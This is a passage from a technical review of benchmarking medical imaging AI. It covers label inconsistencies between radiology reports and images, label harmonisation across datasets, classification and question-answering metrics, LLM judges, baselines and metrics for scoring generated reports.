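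Fytas and colleagues found that image labels and report labels each omitted findings that were positive in the other. The same two radiologists labelled the 650 Cambridge reports without seeing the images, and a senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 469 of the 794 positive image labels (59%) were negative in the report labels, and 245 of the 618 positive report labels (40%) were negative in the image labels.

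Clinical history explains some of the disagreement between report labels and image labels. Opacity is any area that looks denser than it should, and consolidation is one kind of opacity. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever may write "consolidation" where a reader without that information would write only "opacity". The two readers of the reports agreed almost perfectly on consolidation (kappa 0.94), but the report labels and image labels agreed poorly (0.22).

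### How the reference changes a model's score and rank

Fytas and colleagues then scored 21 pretrained models, and further-trained versions of many of them, against both sets of labels. The average AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 with the image labels and 0.71 with the report labels. For lung opacity, the averages were 0.77 and about 0.74.

The ranking of the models also changed. The model that ranked first for consolidation with the image labels ranked 13th with the report labels, and the model that ranked first for atelectasis with the report labels ranked ninth with the image labels. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.96. Some of the changes in rank are due to chance, because a few cases can reorder models with similar scores. One model, MRM, kept a clear lead, with the best average over the four main findings with every set of labels.

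Labels also depend on which section of the report they come from. For 735 MIMIC-CXR cases, radiologists labelled the findings and impression sections separately, and the average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31. A paper that uses report-derived labels should therefore name the section.

The team considers neither type of label better. Image labels test whether a model detects what is visible, and report labels test whether it matches the interpretation that guided the patient's care. Image labels seem fairer for a VLM that receives only the image, since the image doesn't show clinical details such as a fever. If the prompt includes the patient's history, report labels become more reasonable.

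### Uncertain and unmentioned findings

The program that labelled CheXpert marks each finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Testers can count an uncertain finding, such as "possible small effusion", as positive, negative or missing. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues treated uncertain findings as missing, which affects up to 8% of MIMIC-CXR images and up to 13% of CheXpert images, depending on the finding. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective* (2026) leaves out an X-ray with an uncertain effusion only when scoring effusion. It counts a finding as absent if the radiologist did not mention it.

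Li and colleagues measured the effect of such a rule by comparing labels extracted by a language model with the official labels of the Merlin abdominal CT collection. Kappa was 0.94 when they excluded uncertain and missing labels, but 0.43 when they counted them as negative. Accuracy was still 91% under the second rule, because most findings are absent in most patients. The choice mattered much less in training, where five ways of handling uncertain labels gave AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.871.

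Counting unmentioned findings as absent can penalise a good model. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays show an enlarged heart, but the radiologists' reports mention it for only 80 of them. A model that flags all 200 and no others would have a measured precision of 40%, because the other 120 correct answers would count as errors.

Excluding unmentioned findings can also make a dataset smaller and less representative. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the reports for 29,377 chest CT scans from a hospital in Anhui, China, gave no definite answer about hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up through the diaphragm). Excluding those would leave 2,286 scans and raise the prevalence from 0.35% to 4.5%. The remaining patients are probably those whose radiologist had some reason to comment on hiatal hernia. For pleural effusion, only 1% of the reports lacked a definite answer, so exclusion would change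 little.

The best rule therefore depends on the finding. If a report doesn't mention a large effusion, that is fairly good evidence that the patient doesn't have one, but a report that doesn't mention a slightly enlarged heart is poor evidence that the heart is a normal size. A tester who is unsure can score the model under both rules and publish both results.

### One word, several meanings

Most labels in the six chest X-ray datasets that *MOSAIC* (2025) examined appear in only one of them. Labels shared by several datasets may still differ in meaning. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, trained models on each of several public datasets and tested them on the others. Models for cardiomegaly, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusion transferred well. For "infiltration", a loose term for a hazy area in the lung,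 models trained on the Spanish dataset PadChest tended to rank images from the American NIH dataset the wrong way round, and vice versa. When other groups relabelled some NIH images, their pneumonia labels agreed poorly with the originals, with an F1 score of 10%.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that labels differ between datasets more than images do. This fits the fact that only some findings were affected, since a difference in scanners would probably have affected most of them. They argue that better labelling software may not help, because radiologists follow different schools of thought about how to define a finding and whether it is worth reporting.

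Researchers who merge datasets also make different choices about the same labels:

- **Infiltration.** *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* dropped the label as too broad. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) kept it as a separate finding. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective* counted "pneumonic infiltrates" in a German dataset as pneumonia.
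- **Lumps in the lung.** *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* combined NIH's "mass" and "nodule" with CheXpert's "lung lesion" under the name "lesion". *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* made the same combination, on a radiologist's advice, but named it "lung cancer". Many nodules are harmless scars, so a high score for "lung cancer" would mostly show that a model can find lumps.
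- **Enlarged heart.** Some datasets grade severity. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that the TAIX-Ray dataset counts cardiomegaly as present from grade 2, while *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective* counted it from grade 3 in the German dataset, UKA-CXR.

### How to harmonise labels

Label harmonisation maps the labels of several datasets onto one shared list. A tester can do it in four steps.

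1. **List the source labels.** For each dataset, record the name of every label, who or what produced it, and the values it can take.
2. **Write the merge rules.** The rules should be fixed before any model runs, so that nobody can choose the ones that favour a particular model. A clinician should check them, as in *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026), which mapped seven chest X-ray datasets onto the 14 CheXpert labels.
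3. **Mark missing labels as missing.** *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* has 12 shared findings, but CheXpert covers only eight of them. Emphysema is not among the eight. If a tester filled the gap with "no", every emphysema that a model correctly found in CheXpert would count as a false alarm.
4. **Compare only the tasks that the datasets share.** *ORACLE-CT* (2026), a study of abdominal CT, could score 30 findings in the Merlin collection, 27 in one from Duke University and 10 in a third, AMOS. It used only the 10 shared findings to compare all three.

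The last step keeps averages comparable. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.90 on the 10 shared findings in every collection and 0.80 on Merlin's other 20 findings. Its average would be 0.83 on Merlin and 0.90 on AMOS, although it did equally well on the findings they share.

Some labels can be worked out from others. *Taxlifier* (2026) added a "lung opacity" label to the NIH and PadChest datasets, which lack one, by inferring it from more specific labels such as consolidation. The positive labels are reliable because an X-ray with consolidation has an opacity, but the negative labels are less reliable because an X-ray with none of the specific labels may still have one.

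A cautious merge rule can also make a test easier. *ORACLE-CT* had two language models extract the Duke labels independently and kept a label only if both agreed. This removes many mistakes, but probably also the ambiguous cases on which the tested models would do worst.

### A worked case: FOCUS

The *FOCUS* benchmark (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to ten public collections of retinal photographs from Brazil, India, China, France, Spain and Germany. Two of its three yes-or-no tasks concern diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes), which doctors grade from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). The third concerns glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. In photographs, the nerve appears as a pale disc with a hollow, or cup, in the middle, and a cup that is large relative to the disc is a warning sign.

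| Task | Stated definition | What counts as positive in the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy | Grade 1 or more | A grade, a yes-or-no flag, or the folder that holds the image |
| Retinopathy that needs referral | Grade 2 or more, or suspected swelling at the centre of the retina | A grade or a sign of swelling, or the folder |
| Glaucoma damage | Cup-to-disc ratio of 0.6 or more, or a specialist's annotation | A flag for a large cup (two datasets), a confirmed or suspected diagnosis (one), or a glaucoma label (two) |

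The benchmark drops images with missing labels and tests a model on a dataset only if that dataset has labels for the task. Seven datasets have both retinopathy tasks and five have the glaucoma task, which makes 19 combinations. The benchmark scores each combination separately and never pools the images. Only the two Brazilian datasets, BRSET and mBRSET, record image quality, and Restrepo and colleagues compare good and poor photographs only in those two. For the six text-writing models, scores on good and poor photographs differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on average across several metrics.

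The table gives the average AUROC for each type of model. For the image encoders and matching models, the team trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. The text-writing models answered a prompt without extra training.

| Type of model | Any retinopathy | Referral | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image encoders | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.742 |
| Eye-specific image encoders | 0.690 | 0.697 | 0.591 |
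| General matching models | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.745 |
| Eye-specific matching models | 0.814 | 0.770 | 0.719 |
| General text-writing models | 0.685 | 0.651 | 0.630 |
| Medical text-writing models | 0.868 | 0.844 | 0.656 |

Medical training greatly helped the text-writing models, but encoders trained on eye images did worse than general ones. The averages overstate this weakness because two of the seven eye-specific encoders, both versions of a model called RETFound, scored exactly 0.50 on all ten datasets, which suggests a technical fault. Without them, the eye-specific average for any retinopathy would be about 0.77 instead of 0.69, still well below 0.867.

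The gap between general and eye-specific encoders was largest on mBRSET, the only dataset of phone photographs, where the general encoders averaged 0.754 and the eye-specific ones 0.592. Restrepo and colleagues suggest that eye-specific encoders may perform poorly on images from unfamiliar devices, but they warn that mBRSET also differs in its population and labels, so the gap can't be attributed to the phone alone.

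Their other results support the warning. The gap was 0.122 on BRSET and 0.133 on IDRiD, an Indian dataset, and both used desktop cameras. If BRSET is the right comparison, at most about 0.04 of the gap on phone images can be specific to phones. The gap also depends on which encoders are averaged. VisionFM, an eye-specific encoder, scored 0.79 on the phone images, close to the best general encoder (0.80), while four versions of RETFound scored between 0.54 and 0.56.

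### Does a shared name make the criteria equal?

Harmonised labels share a name, but the people who assigned them may have used different criteria. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge this, particularly for glaucoma. They state a cup-to-disc ratio threshold of 0.6, but the benchmark does not apply it to measured ratios from any of the five glaucoma datasets. An eye can be flagged for a large cup without a specialist diagnosing glaucoma, since some healthy people have large cups.

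The hiatal hernia labels in CT-RATE show how far criteria can diverge. Li and colleagues asked Chinese radiologists to reread 554 scans with a positive label, following their own hospital's reporting practice. The radiologists considered only 188 of them (34%) to be reportable hernias. They did not reread negative scans, so the result shows that their threshold was stricter but not how many hernias the original labels missed. A model that matched the original labels perfectly would raise 366 false alarms in these 554 scans by the Chinese radiologists' standard. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) claims that its mapping between NIH and CheXpert labels removes the effect of inconsistent labels. That claim is too strong, because the mapping only matches names and leaves differences in criteria like these in place.

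Differences in labelling criteria matter less when models are compared on the same dataset, since every model is scored against the same labels. A result that recurs across datasets with different criteria is also unlikely to come from one labelling rule. In FOCUS, general encoders beat eye-specific ones on eight of nine datasets, so their advantage over these eye-specific encoders is fairly secure.

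Comparisons between datasets or tasks are much weaker. Every type of model in FOCUS did worse on glaucoma than on retinopathy, and glaucoma may well be harder to recognise in a photograph. But VisionFM's AUROC for glaucoma also varied between datasets, from 0.92 and 0.90 on two of them to 0.75 on G1020, a German collection. The photographs in G1020 may be harder, or its graders may have defined glaucoma differently, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

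To check whether labels from different datasets mean the same thing, one group of specialists could reread a sample from each dataset using the same written definition. Suppose they confirmed 90 of 100 glaucoma labels in one dataset and 60 of 100 in another. Much of a model's lower score on the second dataset could then come from that dataset's labels. Until someone does this, it is sensible to follow Cohen and colleagues' advice and name each task after its source, as in "NIH Pneumonia", so that readers do not assume it means the same as pneumonia in other datasets.

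## Scoring classifications and answers to questions

The choice of metric can decide which model looks better, even on the same images and labels. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays for each finding showed it. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, and HuatuoGPT-Vision had 53.4%. Overall accuracy does not show that HuatuoGPT-Vision missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax, or that MedGemma reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays without it.

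### Five metrics for yes-or-no findings

| Metric | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right | Total failure on one finding, or a habit of always giving the commoner answer |
| AUROC | How well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones | A threshold that misses every case |
| Specificity at 95% sensitivity | Share of patients without the finding whom the model clears when it catches 95% of cases | Whether the same threshold would catch 95% of cases elsewhere |
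| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of positive results that are right | Missed cases, and the effect of prevalence |
| Calibration error | Gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy | Whether the model can tell sick patients from healthy ones |

AUROC depends on which patients are in the test, although it does not depend directly on prevalence. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) tested ordinary image classifiers, not VLMs, and grouped patients by how likely each finding was before the X-ray, as estimated from clinical text. For pleural effusion, one classifier's AUROC was 0.951 in the quarter of patients least likely to have it and 0.870 in the quarter most likely to. With the threshold set in each group to give 95% specificity, sensitivity fell from 71% to 44% between the same two groups. Two hospitals with different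 patients could therefore measure different AUROCs for the same model.

Specificity at 95% sensitivity suits software that rules out disease, which must miss very little. The tester lowers the threshold until the model catches 95% of the positive cases, then measures the share of negative cases that score below it. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this as its main metric for chest X-ray models on 12 datasets. The two best models averaged 37%, so they would flag 63 of every 100 patients without the finding.

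This metric is less reliable when there are few positive cases. In Xu and colleagues' CheXpert test set, 1.7% of the 403 images, or about seven, show a pneumothorax. Catching six of the seven is only 86%, so reaching 95% requires a threshold low enough to catch all seven, and the lowest-scoring of them determines the result. Finding this threshold also requires the test labels, whereas a hospital has to set its threshold before it sees the patients and may then catch more or less than 95% of cases.

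The PPV at any prevalence *p* follows from sensitivity and specificity:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Pleural effusion has a prevalence of 2.9% in the Spanish dataset PadChest and 57% in the German dataset TAIX-Ray. At a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 37%, 1,000 patients from each would give these results:

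| | PadChest (2.9%) | TAIX-Ray (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an effusion whom the model flags | 28 of 29 | 542 of 570 |
| Patients without one whom the model flags | 612 of 971 | 271 of 430 |
| PPV | about 4% | about 67% |

A positive result would almost always be wrong in the first dataset and usually right in the second, although the model behaves identically in both. The example shows only the effect of prevalence. It does not predict how any model would perform on effusions, because the 37% is an average over many findings. Similarly, the average PPV of 18% to 19% that Xu and colleagues report for the two best models does not predict the PPV for any single finding, because it combines findings present in fewer than 1% of images with others present in most.

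The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, that bin has a gap of 0.30. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, was right 61% of the time with an average confidence of 94%.

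Testers can correct much of this afterwards with Platt scaling, which uses labelled cases to fit a curve that converts a model's raw confidence into a more realistic one. For confidence that the models stated in words or numbers, it cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042. It didn't change their AUROC, because the curve keeps the answers in the same order. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model is skilled. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance of disease would have an ECE of zero on a test set where half the patients were ill, but it would be useless for telling ill patients from healthy ones.

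### Similarities, words and probabilities

A matching model produces graded scores, but a text-writing model gives words, and there are several ways to obtain a score from it.

One way to get a continuous score from a yes-or-no answer is to take the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first token and calculate P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). Kale and Bajwa did this for four models on 864 X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. The table also includes an AUROC based only on the yes-or-no answers. With just two possible scores, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, or balanced accuracy.

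| Model | Pneumothoraces detected | AUROC from the answers | AUROC from first-token probabilities | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.767 | 0.841 | 84% | 0.074 |
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.663 | 0.795 | 99% | 0.329 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.500 | 0.641 | 76% | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.500 | 0.586 | 98% | 0.476 |

Lingshu outperforms MedGemma by either method, but a reader who compared MedGemma's 0.795 from one paper with Lingshu's 0.767 from another would conclude the opposite. A paper that reports an AUROC for a text-generating model should therefore explain where the scores came from.

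Kale and Bajwa conclude that HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen have some information about pneumothorax but that their decision thresholds make them always answer "no". This is plausible for HuatuoGPT-Vision, but Qwen's AUROC of 0.586 is so close to chance that no threshold would make its answers useful. A simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal signals reached an AUROC of 0.716 on a second dataset, so the model contains some information that isn't reflected in its answers.

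First-token probabilities are of little use for open questions, or when a model reasons at length before it answers. Byun and colleagues instead asked the model to state its confidence, or sampled up to 100 replies and counted how many gave the most common answer. Both methods also work when a service returns only text. Sampling can fail to rank the cases, however. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 100% on the yes-or-no questions of SLAKE, a public question set, so every case was tied and the AUROC was 0.5, even though 80% of its answers were right.

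That AUROC also measures something different from the one in the table above. Byun and colleagues measured the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Kale and Bajwa measured the probability that an X-ray with a pneumothorax scores higher than one without. The two figures are therefore not comparable, although both describe medical VLMs.

Some models give no score. Xu and colleagues left CheXagent off their curves because it answered only yes or no. They also trained a classifier on the output of CheXagent's image encoder. This classifier produced scores, but they measure the encoder's performance, not the accuracy of the model's answers. A tester can still compare a yes-or-no model with a scoring model at one specificity. If the yes-or-no model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the tester sets the scoring model's threshold to give 90% specificity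 and checks whether its sensitivity is above or below 80%.

### Scoring answers to questions

The format of a question can change which model scores higher. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 questions on 1,000 CT and MRI images and asked about the same diseases in several formats. When the models had to name the disease themselves, MedGemma-4B was right 31% of the time and InternVL3.5-14B, a general-purpose model, 12%. With four options, MedGemma was right 37% of the time and InternVL 47%.

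The four main scoring methods give very different scores to a short answer, such as "frontal lobe" for a brain scan whose reference answer is "right frontal lobe".

In a multiple-choice test, the model has to pick one of the options, so the difficulty depends on the wrong ones. A model that recognises only the lobe has a 50% chance if the options include both the right and the left frontal lobe, but will be right every time if only one option mentions the frontal lobe. Butsanets and colleagues varied how often "no pathology seen" appeared among the options. MedGemma's accuracy was 60.9% when it never appeared and 50.2% when it always did, while InternVL3.5-8B's rose from 45.0% to 46.5%, so MedGemma's lead shrank from 16 percentage points to 4.

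Exact match gives credit only if the reply is identical to the reference, so "frontal lobe" scores zero if the reference is worded differently. This works well for "yes" and "no" but poorly for longer answers.

Token overlap counts shared words. Both words of "frontal lobe" are in the reference, a precision of 100%, and they cover two of its three words, a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 67%. The F1 score is 0.80. BLEU-1, another common measure, takes the precision and lowers it for replies shorter than the reference, here by a factor of e^(1 − 3/2), which gives 0.61. Other replies show how poorly these numbers follow the medical meaning:

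| Reply | Medical judgment | Exact match | Word F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frontal lobe" | Incomplete | 0 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| "left frontal lobe" | Wrong side | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "right frontal lobe of the brain" | Correct | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

BLEU-1 ranks the reply that names the wrong side first and the correct reply last. It also misses synonyms, since "collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" have no words in common. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that word overlap gives little information about short medical answers. The study used word overlap only in a training signal, combined with a measure of similarity in meaning, and relied on an LLM judge (a language model that marks answers) for its tests.

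An LLM judge reads the question, the reference and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. Its verdict on "frontal lobe" may depend on its instructions. Byun and colleagues ask the judge whether the two answers are "semantically equivalent", and a strict judge would reject "frontal lobe" because it omits the side. Butsanets and colleagues used a prompt that also allows replies expressing "a similar meaning", which gives the judge more room to accept the reply.

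The same prompt includes a worked example in which the reference is "right" and the reply "right frontal lobe" is marked correct. But a judge given only text can't check the added detail. If the reference were "frontal lobe" and the tumour were on the left, the reply "right frontal lobe" would be wrong, yet the judge would probably accept it as a more precise version of the reference.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

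Butsanets and colleagues checked their judge, Mistral Large 2.1, on 380 replies, balanced across ten models and between replies the judge had accepted and rejected. Two reviewers marked each reply without knowing which model had written it or what the judge had decided. The paper reports 90.6% agreement between the judge and the reviewers and a Cohen's kappa of 0.72.

These two figures are not quite consistent. If the judge accepted half of the replies, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to 86% agreement. The reviewers' separate results also average about 87%. They agreed with the judge on 94% of replies about anatomy, but only on 81% and 77% of replies about disease, which matter most to a doctor.

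Byun and colleagues compared three language models as judges of 500 replies. Their own judge, the small model Qwen3-4B, agreed with the larger Qwen3-30B on 94.8% of the replies and with GPT-5 on 92.2%. A human expert then marked 125 replies: all 55 on which the judges disagreed, all 35 that every judge had accepted, and 35 of the 410 that every judge had rejected.

| Judge | Replies accepted, of 500 | Precision | Recall |
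|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 (9.0%) | 0.956 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 (12.8%) | 0.906 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86 (17.2%) | 0.860 | 0.961 |

As a judge, Qwen3-4B accepted 64 replies, and the expert agreed with 58 of them, a precision of 0.906. It accepted 58 of the 77 replies that the expert considered correct, a recall of 0.753. The precision is fairly reliable because the expert checked every reply that Qwen3-4B accepted. The true recall could be lower than 0.753 because the expert saw few of the replies that all three judges rejected.

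When comparing papers, the number of replies each judge accepted matters most. The judges agreed on more than nine replies in ten, yet measured accuracy is almost twice as high with Qwen3-30B as with GPT-5. Most of the replies were wrong, and judges can easily agree on those. Byun and colleagues prefer a strict judge because it rarely credits a wrong answer. This is reasonable within a single study, but it lowers scores relative to a study with a more lenient judge. A strict judge could also penalise some models more than others, such as those that paraphrase a lot, and a single agreement figure for all models would not reveal this.

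Shared toolkits remove some of these differences. MedEvalKit, which Alibaba's DAMO Academy released with the Lingshu models, supplies the judge prompt that Butsanets and colleagues used. Two teams with the same toolkit can give the judge the same prompt, but their scores may still differ if they use different judges. The toolkit's prompt uses 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A judge that mistakenly followed the more usual convention would reverse its verdict, so testers should check a few replies by hand.

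Jung and colleagues also tested models on open questions from RadImageNet-VQA, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and a prompt from another project. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.2% in their test and averaged 23.7% on the open questions in Butsanets and colleagues' test. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B scored 32.7% and 29.5%, respectively. The judge, the prompt or the selection of questions may explain these gaps of 3 to 4 points, so a 3-point improvement over a figure copied from another paper could have nothing to do with the model.

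### Baselines

An accuracy of 55% may be good or bad, depending on what a model could score without any skill. With four answer options, guessing gives 25%. For yes-or-no questions, always giving the same answer is a better baseline than guessing. In RadImageNet-VQA, 71.9% of the images are abnormal, so always answering "yes" to "Is this image abnormal?" scores 71.9% and always answering "no" scores 28.1%. Of the 12 models that Butsanets and colleagues tested, only InternVL3.5-14B did better than always answering "yes", scoring 74.4%. GPT-5 scored 27.5%, about the same as always answering "no".

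Another baseline is a language model that receives the question but no image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about chest X-ray findings and the rest about sentences from reports. A text-only version of MedGemma-27B scored 55.3%. Two models that received the X-rays scored lower, LLaVA-Med at 47.9% and Mistral Small 4 at 46.6%. The best system, Gemma 4, scored 68.8%.

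In one part of the question set, every finding asked about was present. The text-only model scored 91.8% there, more than Gemma 4, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Every answer LLaVA-Med gave was "yes". Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of a constant answer because such an answer always scores 50%. On the questions that need the image, Gemma 4 had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%.

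The baseline's accuracy also depends on how unanswered questions are scored. The text-only model responded to 251 questions with a request for the image instead of an answer. Its accuracy was 55.3% with these questions excluded and 49.8% with them counted as wrong.

A high text-only score shows that the questions contain clues to some answers, but not whether a model relies on those clues when it has the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by keeping the question and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. When the new X-ray had the opposite label, a model that read images perfectly would change all its correct answers. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and the smaller MedGemma 1.5 changed only 48% to 54% of theirs, and LLaVA-Med changed none. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists had accuracies of 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

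Questions can also be designed to reveal less about their answers. Without images, the models that Butsanets and colleagues tested scored 11.5% to 33% on the open questions of two older benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and 2% to 10% on RadImageNet-VQA. A score of 40% is therefore stronger evidence of image reading on RadImageNet-VQA than on the older benchmarks.

Rewording the prompt provides another baseline, because a difference between models means little if rewording alone can change a score by as much. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* tested MedGemma on 100 chest X-rays, half with pneumonia, using the options "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Accuracy was 56% when "pneumonia" was listed first and 75% when it was listed second. Another model that scored 65% could therefore appear better or worse than MedGemma, depending on the order of the options.

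The same experiments show how refusals can distort a score. When asked directly whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, Google's general-purpose Gemma model got 15 right and 1 wrong, and refused to answer the other 84. Its accuracy is 15% if refusals count as wrong and 94% if the tester leaves them out. Readers need both figures to understand the result.

Rewording a prompt can also raise sensitivity without improving the model. When Kale and Bajwa required a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT-Vision's sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 0.2% to 79.2%. Its false-positive rate rose by about as much, so its balanced accuracy barely changed.

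### Would a standard set of metrics help?

Readers could compare results more easily if every paper reported the same few numbers. For yes-or-no findings, a sensible minimum would be the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each finding, the number of refusals, and the scores of a constant answer and a text-only model. A hospital could use the counts to calculate sensitivity and specificity, and then the PPV at its own prevalence. Papers on models that give scores could add AUROC, specificity at 95% sensitivity and calibration error. For open questions, the minimum would be to name the judge, publish its prompt and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

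The main argument against a fixed set of metrics is that different uses call for different ones. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), the work of more than 70 experts in imaging, statistics and medicine, gives guidelines and tools for matching metrics to the problem. Its companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), describes how metrics can mislead. By this reasoning, specificity at 95% sensitivity suits software that rules out disease, but software that interrupts a radiologist with urgent alerts needs few false alarms, so sensitivity at a high specificity would be more useful there. A fixed set could also encourage developers to tune their models for the reported operating point.

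Papers can report a small common set of metrics and still add the one that suits their purpose. Publishing the model's output for every case would help more, because readers could then calculate whichever metric they needed or mark open answers again with a newer judge. Privacy need not prevent this. In Xu and colleagues' study, a hospital in Nanjing ran the models on its own computers, kept the X-rays, and sent out only anonymised outputs and labels.

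## Scoring written reports

A radiology report can contain a dozen facts, while an answer to a question about a scan usually contains one. Two radiologists who see the same things may also describe them in very different words. Most report metrics compare the model's text with a reference report that a radiologist wrote for the same scan, but they differ in how they measure agreement.

### From two reports to one number

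*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the metrics for written reports from simple word counts to language models used as judges. BLEU, which testers also use for short answers, counts the words and word sequences that the model's report shares with a reference report. ROUGE measures how much of the reference the model reproduces. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can count as a partial match.

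Label metrics reduce each report to a checklist. For CheXbert F1, a program marks the 14 CheXpert findings in the generated report and the reference report, and the F1 score measures how well the two lists agree.

Entity metrics compare medical terms. RadGraph-F1 uses a trained model to tag the body parts and observations in each report and link them, for example "effusion" with "pleural". It then calculates an F1 score from the tags and links that the reports share. RaTEScore accepts synonyms and gives more weight to terms that matter for the diagnosis.

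RadCliQ combines four measures in a formula fitted to predict how many errors radiologists would find in a report. The measures are BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and the similarity between CheXbert's internal representations of the generated and reference reports. Because RadCliQ estimates a number of errors, a lower value is better, unlike with BLEU, RaTEScore and the F1 scores.

LLM judges read both reports. GREEN uses a language model to list the findings that match and to count six kinds of error: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, and comparisons with earlier scans that the model invented or left out. The score is

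$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

CRIMSON, a newer judge, considers the patient's context, weights errors by their seriousness and ignores normal findings. Its scores run from −1 to 1.

These methods can score the same report very differently. Suppose the reference reads "Large left pleural effusion. Normal heart size. No pneumothorax." and the model writes "Small left pleural effusion. Normal heart size. No pneumothorax." The model's report badly understates the amount of fluid, which could delay treatment.

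- **BLEU-2** looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. With full stops counted as words, 11 of the model's 12 words and 10 of its 11 pairs occur in the reference, so the score is √(11/12 × 10/11) = 0.91.
- **CheXbert F1** is 1, because effusion is the only finding present in either report and the labels do not record its size.
- **GREEN** is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 if the judge matches the heart and the pneumothorax and counts the wrong severity as a significant error.

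A second model generates the report "There is a large effusion on the left. The heart is not enlarged. Pneumothorax is absent." Every statement is correct, but the report and the reference have no two-word sequence in common.

| Generated report | BLEU-2 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates the effusion | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Correct, in other words | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BLEU-2 ranks the dangerous report higher, and CheXbert F1 gives both reports the same score. GREEN ranks them correctly if its judge model treats the rewording as equivalent to the original.

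### The same findings, written in twelve ways

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, measured how much a score depends on the writing habits of the radiologist who wrote the reference. With a radiologist's guidance, they listed habits that vary between reports without changing the medical meaning, and defined 12 ways to rewrite a report:

| Habit | Rewritings |
|---|---|
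| Layout | Headings and lists, or continuous prose |
| Placement | Content moved between the findings and the impression |
| Completeness | Every normal finding, or only the key findings |
| Anatomical detail | Each structure separately, or whole organs |
| Measurements | Words such as "moderate" in place of numbers |
| Terminology | "Enlarged cardiac silhouette" for "cardiomegaly" |
| Hedging | "Concerning for" in place of "worrisome for" |
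| Negation | "No pleural effusion", or "pleural spaces are clear" |

The paper's method, REREF, uses OpenAI's o3 model to rewrite a reference in one of the 12 ways, then to check that the new version has the intended style and the same clinical meaning. If the check fails, o3 tries again, up to a limit of five attempts. The checking step also flags impossible requests, such as replacing the measurements in a report that has none.

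Thirteen board-certified radiologists then checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, ten for each rewriting in each of four chest X-ray datasets. They found no difference that would affect the patient's care in 98.8% of the pairs. The other six pairs differed in ways that could lead to different decisions. The rewritten report seemed at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of pairs.

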